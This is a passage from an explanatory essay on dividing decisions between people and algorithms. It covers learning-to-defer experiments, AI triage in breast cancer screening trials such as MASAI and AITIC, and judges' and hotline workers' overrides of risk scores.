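One way around this is to combine the two opinions on every case. That brings in the doctor's private knowledge without a router, but it requires her to read every scan. And if the person and the machine look at the same evidence, a formula that treats their opinions as independent counts that evidence twice. Nalisnick and colleagues tested this on 28,997 human image classifications, and the best-calibrated model never gave the best combined result.

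### Who should do the routing

The human may have information that the router lacks, which is a reason to let the human decide when to use the machine. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues tested this with online workers in 2018 (*Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*). The workers had to assign each of 100 photographs to one of ten classes. One group worked alone. A second group knew the overall accuracy of an image-recognition program and could pass any photograph to it, but couldn't see its answers. In a third arrangement, the program chose which photographs to pass to a person.

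| Arrangement | Images classified correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7 |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0 |
| AI alone | 77.0 |
| AI that could delegate to people | 87.0 |

People who could delegate images to the program did not do significantly better than people working alone, and did worse than the program would have done alone. When the program delegated, only three of the 146 human-AI pairs scored below the program alone. A perfect division of the images between person and program would have scored 89.9 per cent.

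The program passed an image to a person when its confidence was below 71.7 per cent, the average accuracy of the people working alone. This single threshold, like Chow's, captured most of the possible gain without any estimate of which images people find easy. Learning to defer helps more when a person's accuracy varies greatly between cases on which the machine is equally unsure.

In a second experiment with 453 people, the researchers investigated why people delegated badly. They asked everyone to rate their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. They advised one group to delegate any image rated below 4, and for another group the software delegated those images automatically. The share of images delegated rose from 13 per cent to about 34 per cent in both groups, so people were willing to use the AI. Accuracy rose only from 74.8 per cent to 76.7 and 77.5 per cent in the two groups, and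 neither figure differed significantly from the 77 per cent that the AI achieved alone.

Fügener and colleagues concluded that people misjudged their own ability. On images that most people classified correctly, certainty fell as difficulty rose. On harder images, where good delegation matters most, certainty was unrelated to difficulty, so people delegated them more or less at random. Certainty still gave some indication of accuracy. When people in the group without advice chose not to delegate an image, they were right on 87 per cent of those they felt surest about and 43 per cent of those they felt least sure about.

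In a later experiment, people saw the correct answer and the AI's answer after every image, but neither their accuracy nor their delegation improved significantly. The AI still delegated well when the researchers gave it low-resolution images. Its own accuracy fell to 54 per cent and people's was 48 per cent, but together they reached about 63 per cent with a threshold of 0.50.

These results favour machine routing for everyday images and untrained people. They are weaker evidence about specialists, who may know their own limits better, although Fügener and colleagues cite research in which training barely improved this self-knowledge. The researchers also simulated the machine's routing afterwards. People in that group classified all 100 images, and the researchers counted only the answers the program would have asked for.

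More recent work suggests that the best router depends on the task and the model. *Should I Stay or Should I Show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) compared a learned policy for showing people extra information, such as a machine's prediction, with letting people request it. In two user studies, the learned policy did better or about as well, depending on the task. One possible reason for the uneven results is that people follow advice less when they have not asked for it.

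*Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that had no special router. A model and a person each controlled a figure in a maze, and on every turn the model chose which of them would move. Three models that could solve such mazes alone almost always moved their own figure first when the person had no shorter route. When the person's route was shorter, they involved the person on 78 to 83 per cent of first moves. A fourth model, Command R, solved only 22 per cent of mazes alone and was not selective in this way. The four human players had all co-written the paper. A map also showed which partner was better placed, whereas a person's skill at reading scans is much harder to observe.

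### Designing a machine for the cases it will get

If people do choose when to delegate, the designer can still adapt the machine to their choices. Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, studied people who cannot tell certain cases apart and so have to treat them alike. In one of their examples, a buyer can delegate to a shopping agent. Only the buyer knows her preferences and how urgently she needs an item, and only the agent has information about market trends.

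In their numerical example, the buyer can distinguish four kinds of situation and the machine can distinguish four. Each cell below gives the correct action, which for the shopping agent would be the highest price worth paying. All sixteen cells are equally likely, and the loss is the square of the distance from the correct number.

| What the person sees | Machine sees K1 | Machine sees K2 | Machine sees K3 | Machine sees K4 |
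|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| C2 | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| C3 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| C4 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The person knows only the row, so her best action is the row's average. In row C3 that is always right, but in each of the other rows it gives an average loss of 272. A machine designed to do as well as possible alone uses the column averages, which are 14, 12, 40 and 10. The person does best to delegate every row except C3 to this machine, which gives the team an average loss of 54.5.

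But the C3 cases distort the machine's averages even though it never receives them. If the designer leaves them out, the machine's actions become 5.33, 2.67, 40 and 0, and the team's loss drops to 5.33. The redesigned machine is worse alone, with an average loss of 268 against the original's 202. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the machine that performs best alone can do arbitrarily worse in a team than the one designed for delegation. Mozannar and Sontag's straight-line classifier illustrates the same principle, since it did best when it ignored the group that the human handled well.

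Finding the best machine means finding the best set of cases for it to handle. This problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large instance in a reasonable time, although some simpler versions can be solved efficiently. A company might instead release a general machine, see where people use it, retrain it for those cases and repeat. This process always settles on a design, but it may be one that small changes can't improve even though a very different design would be better. In simulations the result was often close to the optimum. A company that designs for maximum use can end up with a much worse machine, because the machine people delegate to most often is not always the one that helps them most.

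The model assumes that people know, for each kind of case they can recognise, whether they or the machine will do better on average. Fügener and colleagues' experiments cast doubt on this, and misjudging who will do better leads to larger losses when the machine is specialised. If the person wrongly delegates row C3, the average loss there is 590 with the general machine and 1,049 with the specialised one.

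### When the human side changes

Most of these methods treat human accuracy as fixed for each case, but Fügener and colleagues found that it changed greatly between experiments. On the same task, people who could delegate classified about 74 per cent of the images correctly in 2018 and 53 per cent in February 2021. The researchers link the drop to online workers generally performing worse during the pandemic. An algorithm still using the 2018 threshold would have kept sending images to people on the assumption that they were right 72 per cent of the time.

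To notice such a change, an organisation needs recent records of human decisions and the correct answers. Such records are scarce even in research. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) found only two public real-world datasets suitable for training a router to choose among several people. One has 4,374 chest X-rays. The other has 1,471 tweets labelled by 170 workers, who labelled an average of 87 tweets each, too few to learn much about which kinds of tweets any one worker labels well.

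Alves and colleagues responded to the shortage of records by building a dataset of bank-account applications with 50 simulated fraud analysts, who vary in skill and bias and sometimes decide similar cases differently. The dataset allows repeatable tests, but the analysts behave only in ways that their designers thought to include. A live router makes the shortage worse, because once it sends all cases of one type to the machine, the organisation stops learning how well people would decide them.

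People also have limited time. The basic rule judges each case separately, so it could send 300 cases to a team that can handle 100. The fraud dataset therefore limits how many applications each analyst can take in a batch and marks some analysts as absent. The limit has to apply to each working period, because spare time at the end of a month doesn't help an applicant who is waiting at the start. When capacity is short, it is sensible to send the cases in which the human adds most. Giacchetta and colleagues prove the equivalent result for showing information on a limited budget. A full queue raises the penalty for asking a person in the deferral rule. In the three-case example, the second case goes to the human only while that penalty is below 0.10.

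Deferral may change the people who review the cases. A radiologist who used to read every mammogram would mainly see those that were difficult for the AI. Each would probably take longer, and a larger share might show cancer than the 1.6 per cent in the English test set, so habits formed by reading every scan might no longer suit the work. Fügener and colleagues suggest that people may enjoy the work more when a machine removes the routine cases. Bainbridge's argument about fading skills is a reason for concern, however, because radiologists learn what normal looks like from routine scans. Neither the CoDoC tests nor the image experiments can show how deferral changes people, since both used the answers of people who had seen every case.

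No person checks the cases that the machine keeps, so a confident error can go unnoticed until its consequences appear, which in breast screening may take years. An organisation could send a random sample of those cases to people. This would use up some of the time saved, but it would keep the records up to date and give people practice on ordinary cases. However, a small sample, like a short trial, would probably miss rare errors.

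## Breast cancer screening: scans that no radiologist reads

The CoDoC tests reused old mammograms, so no woman's diagnosis depended on the results. Other researchers have used AI in live screening programmes, and in one Spanish trial the software classed almost two-thirds of the scans as normal without a radiologist reading them.

### How a screening programme decides

Many European programmes use *double reading*, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram independently. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the German procedure. If either radiologist finds a scan suspicious, both discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, the programme *recalls* the woman for further tests, such as ultrasound and sometimes a biopsy. In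 the study, 42 of every 1,000 women were recalled and 6 had cancer. Radiologists therefore do 2,000 readings to find about six cancers, and many programmes are short of radiologists.

An *interval cancer* is one that doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. The radiologists may have missed it at the screening, or it may have grown since. In Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'*, the Swedish radiologist Kristina Lång calls the interval cancer rate a very good stand-in for deaths from breast cancer.

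Researchers who test an arrangement that takes less work often want to show that it is *noninferior*, meaning that it is not worse than the current one by more than a margin they chose beforehand. In choosing the margin, they judge how much harm to accept in return for less work. They then calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of results that the data make plausible, and no part of that range may be worse than the margin allows. Suppose double reading finds 6.0 cancers per 1,000 women and the margin is 10 per cent, which puts the limit at 5.4. A new arrangement that finds 6.1, with a range from 5.2 to 7.0, fails because the trial was too small to rule out a rate below 5.4. One that finds 5.8, with a range from 5.5 to 6.1, passes, although it probably finds fewer cancers than double reading.

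### Three ways to divide the reading

AI can advise the radiologists, replace one of them, or clear low-risk scans alone.

Eisemann and colleagues studied AI in an advisory role in PRAIM, which followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites. The software tagged scans that it scored as clearly normal. If a radiologist marked a scan as normal but the software scored it as highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert showed the suspicious area and prompted a second look. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, and 204 of the women with accepted alerts turned out to have cancer. Radiologists chose scan by scan whether to use the software, and some used it mainly for scans with the normal tag, so the researchers had to correct for this statistically.

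ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women, tested AI as a replacement for one of the two readers. When the software and the remaining radiologist disagreed, the case went to the usual consensus meeting. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviews 13 studies, most of them simulations, and warns that replacing a reader may simply shift work to the people who settle disagreements. For the GEMINI study in Aberdeen, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the main arrangement would cut human readings by 31 per cent if one person settled each extra dispute, but by only 19 per cent if three people did.

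*Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* used 2,652 stored scans to test the idea of leaving some scans unread. It found that a cut-off that roughly halved radiologists' reading workload would also have excluded scans containing 7 per cent of the cancers. Of two later trials, the Spanish trial AITIC left some scans unread in a working programme, while the Swedish trial MASAI used AI to decide whether one or two radiologists read each scan.

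| Study | Role of the AI | Radiologists per scan | Change in reading work | Cancers found per 1,000, with AI and without | Recalls (%), with AI and without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM | Advises | Two | No readings removed | 6.7 and 5.7 | 3.7 and 3.8 |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Replaces one reader | One, plus consensus | Half of first readings removed | 4.7 and 4.5 | 2.8 and 2.9 |
| MASAI | Sets the number of readers | One or two | 44% less | 6.4 and 5.0 | 2.2 and 2.0 (first 80,033 women) |
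| AITIC | Clears low-risk scans | None or two | 63.6% less | 7.3 and 6.3 | 5.5 and 4.8 |

The programmes differ in whom they invite, how often, and how readily they recall women, so the figures can be compared only within a row.

### MASAI: one reader or two

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). The software, Transpara, gave each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the radiologists also saw the software's marks on suspicious areas. According to Sossavi and colleagues, the programme recalled women with the riskiest 1 per cent of scans unless a radiologist saw an obvious false alarm.

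Over two years, 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the control group developed interval cancers, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000. The ratio of the rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could plausibly range from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. The AI arrangement passed as noninferior because that upper limit was within the trial's 20 per cent margin, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers. The arrangement would have failed with the 10 per cent margin that Eisemann and colleagues used for detection.

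The evidence that screening found more cancers in the AI group is stronger. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives the rates as 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, a statistically significant difference. Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without, while specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared in the two years afterwards. Many of the other additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and treating them earlier may help, but some might never have harmed the woman. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* is more hopeful, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

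In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), a radiologist noted that MASAI covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and that its readers had moderate to high experience. In remarks published by the health-care outlet AJMC, Gommers said the study did not support replacing professionals with AI, since at least one radiologist still had to read every scan.

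### AITIC: two readers or none

AITIC, a trial of 31,301 women in Córdoba, used the same version of Transpara as MASAI, but no radiologist read the scans with low scores (1 to 7). Those scans counted as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help. Elías-Cabot and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, and OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes them.

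This arrangement needed 22,768 readings and found 228 cancers, while standard double reading needed 62,602 and found 198. Recalls rose by 14.8 per cent, exceeding the 5 per cent margin for noninferiority. About 13 per cent of recalled women had cancer under both arrangements.

The two arrangements together found 252 cancers. Both found 174, only the AI arrangement found 54, and only standard reading found 24. Of those 24, the software had cleared the scans for 11, and radiologists in the AI arrangement had looked at the other 13 and not recalled the women. Those 11 were among 19,917 cleared scans, or about one in 1,800.

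In AITIC, radiologists read the high-score scans with AI support, and the AI cleared the low-score scans without a radiologist. The additional detections came from the scans read with AI support, while clearing scans reduced the workload but missed 11 cancers. A programme that used AI support on the high-score scans and had two radiologists read each of the others as usual would have found 239 cancers, with no reduction in readings. Reading the low-score scans this way would have taken 39,834 readings, or about 3,600 for each cancer found among them, compared with 316 per cancer in the standard arrangement as a whole.

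A single reader, the compromise MASAI used, would have caught some of the cancers missed in this way. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), by ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, reports that for 10 of the 11 (91 per cent), only one of the two standard readers had spotted the cancer. A single reader would therefore have caught about six of them on average.

### What the paired design leaves out

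The AITIC researchers applied both arrangements to every woman's scan. This made the comparison more precise, because differences between two groups of women could not distort it. It also protected the women, because none of them depended on the AI alone. Those with the 11 cancers that the software cleared were still diagnosed, because two radiologists had also read their scans.

Because each woman's scans went through both arrangements, the trial cannot show what happens to women whose scans no radiologist reads. The researchers knew of a cancer only if one of the arrangements had found it. A cancer that both missed appears only later, either between screenings (an interval cancer) or at the next screening, and counts equally against both. A cancer that the AI cleared but the radiologists caught cannot become an interval cancer, because it has already been found. MASAI avoided this problem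 by assigning each woman to only one arrangement.

Norwegian data suggest that cleared scans contain more cancers than AITIC could count. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, researchers looked up the AI scores of scans from women whose outcome they knew. Only 26 of 949 cancers found at screening had scores of 1 to 7, but 109 of 305 interval cancers did. Human readers had also passed those 109, so leaving the scans unread would not have caused the misses. But counting only the cancers that radiologists found doesn't fully measure how safe a low score is. To measure the full effect, researchers would have to randomly assign some women to have their low-risk scans left unread, then track the cancers that appear later.

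### Why remove the reader instead of advising one

PRAIM shows that a radiologist may add little on scans that the AI rates as normal. Among 154,891 such scans in its AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women and found 20 cancers, so they recalled about 94 women without cancer for each woman with it. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read these scans, the detection rate would still have been 16.7 per cent higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6 per cent higher in the actual study, and the recall rate would have been 15 per cent lower than in the control group.

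Radiologists may also read a scan less well once they see that the AI has tagged it normal. They spent a median of 16 seconds on these scans, compared with 30 seconds on scans without a tag. Radiologists in the AI group found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 scans tagged normal, while those in the control group found 0.23 per 1,000 scans that the AI had rated the same way. This is weak evidence of automation bias, because the rates are based on only 20 and 25 cancers, the groups were not randomly assigned, and radiologists in the AI group recalled slightly more of these women.

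A more general argument comes from an experiment on chest X-rays. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of disease in past cases. Sometimes the radiologists saw only the X-ray, and sometimes they also saw the AI's prediction, the patient's clinical history or both. The researchers judged the answers against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

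The AI alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Showing them its predictions moved their estimates 18 per cent closer to the AI's but did not improve their average accuracy. Confident predictions that disease was absent made them more accurate, uncertain predictions made them less accurate, and the two effects cancelled out. The radiologists did have something to contribute, because clinical history, which the AI lacked, improved their answers.

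To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a simple model of how a radiologist combines the two opinions:

log-odds of the final estimate = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds of the radiologist's own estimate).

The odds are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would have b = d = 1 and would count only what the AI adds to their own reading. The radiologists had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so they gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray as their own reading.

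Suppose a disease affects 10 per cent of patients. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability of disease at 40 per cent, while the AI's prediction is 30 per cent. Because 30 is more than 10, she treats the prediction as further evidence of disease, and in the fitted model her estimate rises to about 50 per cent. But the AI's prediction is probably based on the same shadow, so its lower figure may be a reason for her to lower her estimate.

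Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI advice. This supports the kind of routing used in learning to defer.

The conclusion fits AITIC only in part. Leaving low-score scans to the software is consistent with it, but radiologists who had the AI's help found the 54 additional cancers. This may be because mammography software marks a location that a radiologist can check, while the chest X-ray experiment supplied a probability. PRAIM's safety net also appeared only after the radiologist had assessed the scan, which Eisemann and colleagues say limits automation bias. The case for removing the radiologist is therefore much stronger for scans that the AI scores as low-risk than for screening as a whole.

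### Liability, new equipment and lost skills

When no radiologist has read a scan, it is unclear who is responsible for a missed cancer. ScreenPoint Medical states in its disclaimer that decisions about patients should not rest solely on Transpara's analysis, so a clinic that left scans unread would be using it in a way its maker does not endorse. A radiologist's signature settles who is responsible, but not always fairly. Someone who spends 16 seconds on a scan tagged "normal" could take the blame for the software's mistake, which Elish calls being in a "moral crumple zone". Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the AITIC researchers want further study of the legal questions.

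Supporters can reply that the AI arrangement missed fewer cancers in total. ScreenPoint Medical compares 11 cancers missed with its software to 54 missed without it. The like-for-like figures from AITIC, 24 and 54, still favour the AI, but the women whose cancers it missed are not the women it helped. A woman whose scan the software wrongly cleared could point out that standard practice would have found her cancer.

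Changes in equipment are a more practical danger. In Aberdeen, de Vries and colleagues froze updates to the mammography machines because earlier work had suggested that updates might alter the AI's performance. The AI still flagged 14.6 per cent of scans, up from 13.0 per cent in an earlier study at the same site. The cause may have been chance or an update made before the study began. The vendor had recommended recalibrating the software, but time and governance constraints prevented it. Because radiologists backed up the AI, the increase mainly created extra work. In an arrangement like AITIC's, a fall in the share of scans flagged would move cancers into the group that no radiologist reads.

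A change in the kind of scan can matter as much. About 45 per cent of the women in AITIC had tomosynthesis, which builds up a layered image of the breast, but 9 of the 11 cancers in scans that the software cleared were in this group. The rate per woman was more than five times that for ordinary mammography. A programme that switched from mammography to tomosynthesis might therefore miss more cancers even if the software stayed the same.

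The second condition for trust is that people can notice such a failure in time, which would be hard here. AITIC's figures imply that if radiologists checked 1,000 cleared scans a month, they would find about one cancer every two months. If the rate of misses doubled, they would find about one a month, and it could take years to tell that increase from chance. Programmes can more quickly detect a change in the share of scans the AI clears. In *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* (Radiology Business), Elías-Cabot and colleagues call for automatic checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the AI before any programme leaves scans unread.

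The objection that radiologists would lose practice on ordinary scans has less direct evidence. Under AITIC's arrangement, they would detect cancer in about 20 of every 1,000 scans they read, compared with 6 under double reading. MASAI's readers were fairly experienced, like the first supervisors in Bainbridge's account, who still had the skills of manual work. MASAI's results may therefore not hold for radiologists who train with AI from the start.

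If a programme cut its staff to match AITIC's workload and then had to turn the software off, its radiologists would have 2.7 times as many readings to do. Smaller interruptions are common enough to plan for. In Aberdeen, an IT error kept the scans of 29 per cent of women from reaching the AI, and about 10 per cent of the remaining scans were outside the software's intended use. Programmes need radiologists for those scans too.

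### What programmes may do in 2026

Regulators and screening programmes have accepted AI more readily as an aid than as the only reader. ScreenPoint Medical stated in March 2026 that the US Food and Drug Administration had not cleared its Transpara software to rule out cancer autonomously. The software's European CE certificate did not cover that use either. Transpara's approved role is to assist a physician reading the scan.

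AI is already in routine use in breast cancer screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have begun to introduce it. In Denmark, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, while recalls fell by about 20 per cent and the reading workload by a third. But in 2025 Danish guidelines prohibited fully replacing radiologists, the researcher Mohammad Talal Elhakim explained in RSNA's *Easing Workload Pressures While Maintaining Cancer Detection Accuracy*.

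Britain has been more cautious. AuntMinnieEurope's *Study: AI still not ready for routine use in mammography* reports that, before MASAI's final results, the UK National Screening Committee judged the evidence on accuracy and on outcomes across the whole screening pathway not strong enough. A regulator that wanted to go further could let scans go unread in stages, as Utah has done with prescription renewals, starting with the lowest-scoring scans while radiologists read the rest.

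## Bail judges and child-welfare workers: does the power to overrule help?

When a screening programme leaves scans to software alone, nobody can overrule the software on those scans. In many public bodies, by contrast, a program makes recommendations and an official may override any of them. Overrides improve decisions only if officials use them mainly when the program is wrong. Researchers have studied whether they do so in American bail courts and at a child-abuse hotline, with very different results.

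### Outcomes that nobody sees

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The decision depends on predicting what the defendant would do if released, such as miss a court date or commit a crime. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm on past New York City cases to make this prediction and compared its choices with the judges'.

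The comparison is difficult because the records include outcomes only for released defendants. If the algorithm would release someone a judge jailed, nobody knows how that person would have behaved if released. Released defendants with the same criminal record are an unreliable guide, because the judge may have jailed that person for a reason missing from the file, such as a threat made in court.

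Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of the problem by comparing lenient and strict judges who see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 defendants out of 100 and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90 and count the 10 that the algorithm rates riskiest as jailed. They know how the remaining 80 behaved, so they can compare them with the strict judge's 80.

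In their simulation of the whole city, the algorithm could cut crime by up to about 25 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or jail up to about 42 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, the risk that New York law directed judges to consider. The citywide figures are less certain than the comparison between judges because they rely on estimates of how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

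To find out where the judges went wrong, Kleinberg and colleagues also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions. They concluded that a key problem was that judges responded to noise as if it were a signal.

These figures describe an algorithm that decides alone, but courts that adopted risk scores left the decision to judges. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, report that the expected falls in jailing rarely happened, and that researchers largely attribute this to wide differences in how closely judges followed the scores. Judges do respond to the scores, however. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that felony defendants with higher scores received longer sentences and those with lower scores shorter ones.

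The economist Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. One explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation risks less blame if the defendant reoffends. If so, a recommendation may change a judge's decision without changing how risky the judge thinks the defendant is.

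### Judges who overrule a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined what happens when judges reject such advice. It used 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The algorithm recommended jail for anyone with the highest new-arrest score. Judges overrode 12 per cent of its recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to jail.

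A judge may override the algorithm because she is more lenient than its designers, even if she agrees with its ranking of defendants. To exclude this difference in preference, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 85 of every 100 defendants, they compared her choices with the 85 that the algorithm rated safest. The measure is

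Δ = M(judge) − M(algorithm),

where M is the percentage of released defendants who miss court or are rearrested. A positive Δ means that the judge's choices led to more misconduct than the algorithm's would have.

M(algorithm) includes people whom judges jailed, so the researchers had to estimate it. They took all defendants with scores below a given cut-off and plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those released. They then extended the line to a release rate of 100 per cent, where no outcomes would be missing, and repeated this for other cut-offs. The method works because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random within each shift. Without this near-random assignment, the data would be consistent with any share of underperforming judges from 0 to 98 per cent.

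By this estimate, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10 per cent did better. On average the judges raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. An estimated 69 per cent did worse than a random choice of whom to release, although that figure has a standard error of 14 points, compared with 6 points for the 90 per cent figure. Under a more cautious method that relied less on extending the line, at least 87 per cent still did worse than the algorithm.

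The study's averages give no sign that the judges were jailing the riskiest defendants. Of every 100 defendants, the judges released 83, and about 13 of those (15.9 per cent) went on to miss court or be rearrested. If the judges had released all 100, an estimated 14.7 would have done so. The 17 they jailed would therefore have added only about 1.5, a rate of 9 per cent, which is lower than the rate among those they released. The margin of error is wide enough that the two groups may have been equally risky.

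### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked, such as a description of the charges or a note about mental illness. Angelova and colleagues tested this by building a second algorithm that predicted the judges' decisions from the information the original algorithm had. The better judges outperformed the second algorithm's imitation of them, so their extra information was helping, but the weaker judges did worse than its imitation of them, so whatever they added was mostly noise.

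The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state, and too little to the aggravating factors that court staff had noted. They also overreacted to other cases. After hearing a case in which a defendant was accused of a serious violent offence while on release, they jailed more low-risk defendants, which did not detectably reduce misconduct. In a survey, they attached more importance than the better judges to demographic factors such as race, and less to mental health, drug use and money.

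The judges' years of experience, political affiliation and legal training did not predict their performance. Judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but that group is loosely defined. It includes every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90 per cent. Judges had about 600 cases each on average, which was enough to estimate the share of good judges but generally not enough to tell reliably whether a particular judge was one of them.

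The researchers found little sign that the judges were pursuing some goal other than preventing misconduct. When offences were weighted by their cost to society, 91 per cent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. About a third produced smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm, but more accurate judges also tended to be fairer.

Results from one kind of override may not apply to another. A parole override changes what happens to a person after release, while a bail override only determines who goes free. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, studied parole officers who could change the level of supervision that an algorithm recommended. When officers moved people to stricter supervision, reoffending consistently fell. The officers may have recognised risks that the algorithm missed, but closer supervision may also reduce reoffending no matter who receives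 it.

### Allegheny County's faulty scores

Workers at the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls warrant an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that calculates a risk score from 1 to 20 using public records. One of its two models predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home, and the other predicts whether someone will call about the child again. The worker sees the highest score that either model gives any child in the case. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the program flags the case, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

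The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the program had been calculating scores with histories missing. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault as an experiment that would have been unethical to run deliberately. They obtained the scores workers had seen up to December 2017 and compared them with scores recalculated from corrected data.

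The program showed the correct score in fewer than a quarter of the 10,946 cases that Fogliato and colleagues analysed in their later paper. The displayed score was too low in 53 per cent of cases and too high in 24 per cent, although most of the errors were small. Of the 2,849 cases that should have had a flag, 1,958 did not show one.

Workers resisted many of the scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60 per cent of those with underestimated scores for investigation, compared with about 30 per cent of the others. They sent cases that deserved a flag for investigation at about the same rate whatever score the program displayed. Workers still paid some attention to the program, because after its introduction they sent more high-risk cases and fewer low-risk ones for investigation.

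The result is harder to interpret because the fault could affect only families with a history to omit, so cases with underestimated scores may have differed from others in ways that any worker would notice. Fogliato and colleagues therefore checked what happened after the investigations. Cases with underestimated scores were more likely to lead to services for the family or a reopened case than other cases with the same corrected score, which suggests that workers were right to investigate them. But this check has the same gap as the bail data, because nobody investigated the calls that workers closed.

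It is less clear how well workers rejected scores that were too high. In the 2020 analysis, they investigated 57 per cent of wrongly flagged cases, compared with 66 per cent of all flagged cases. The later analysis suggests that wrong flags may still have led to unnecessary investigations, a possible sign of automation bias. Only 41 cases were wrongly flagged, so the evidence for either conclusion is weak.

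Workers' power to overrule the program also limited racial disparities. If the program had chosen the cases alone, it would have sent 66 per cent of cases involving Black children for investigation and 51 per cent of the rest, a gap of 15 percentage points. With workers making the final decisions, the gap was 9 points, about the same as before they had the program.

### Why the results differ

Angelova and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm that worked as intended, while the Allegheny researchers studied hotline workers whose program was faulty. The Allegheny results show that people can compensate for a faulty tool, but not that the workers' overrides would have beaten the program's correct scores.

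The judges and hotline workers also had different information. Bail judges usually decided from the written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so they had little evidence beyond what was on the page with the score. Hotline workers had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still contained the correct history. They also had time to check those records, and many had experience reading them from before the program existed. Newer workers may lack that skill, a problem Bainbridge predicted for the second generation of plant operators.

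Bail judges and hotline workers also have different goals. Bail judges in the city could legally consider only the risk of misconduct, which is what the algorithm predicted. Hotline workers ask whether a child is at risk, and removal from home is only a rough measure of that. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) point out that a family may need help that does not involve taking the child away. They found cases that workers treated as high-risk but a model trained to predict removal did not. A worker who overrides the score in such a case may be pursuing the agency's actual goal better than the program does.

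Caution also has opposite effects on feedback in the two settings. A judge who jails a defendant never learns whether it was necessary, but may well hear about a released defendant who commits a crime. At the hotline, the cautious choice is to investigate, which produces evidence about the family. Neither study measured how much feedback reached the people deciding, so its effect on their overrides is uncertain.

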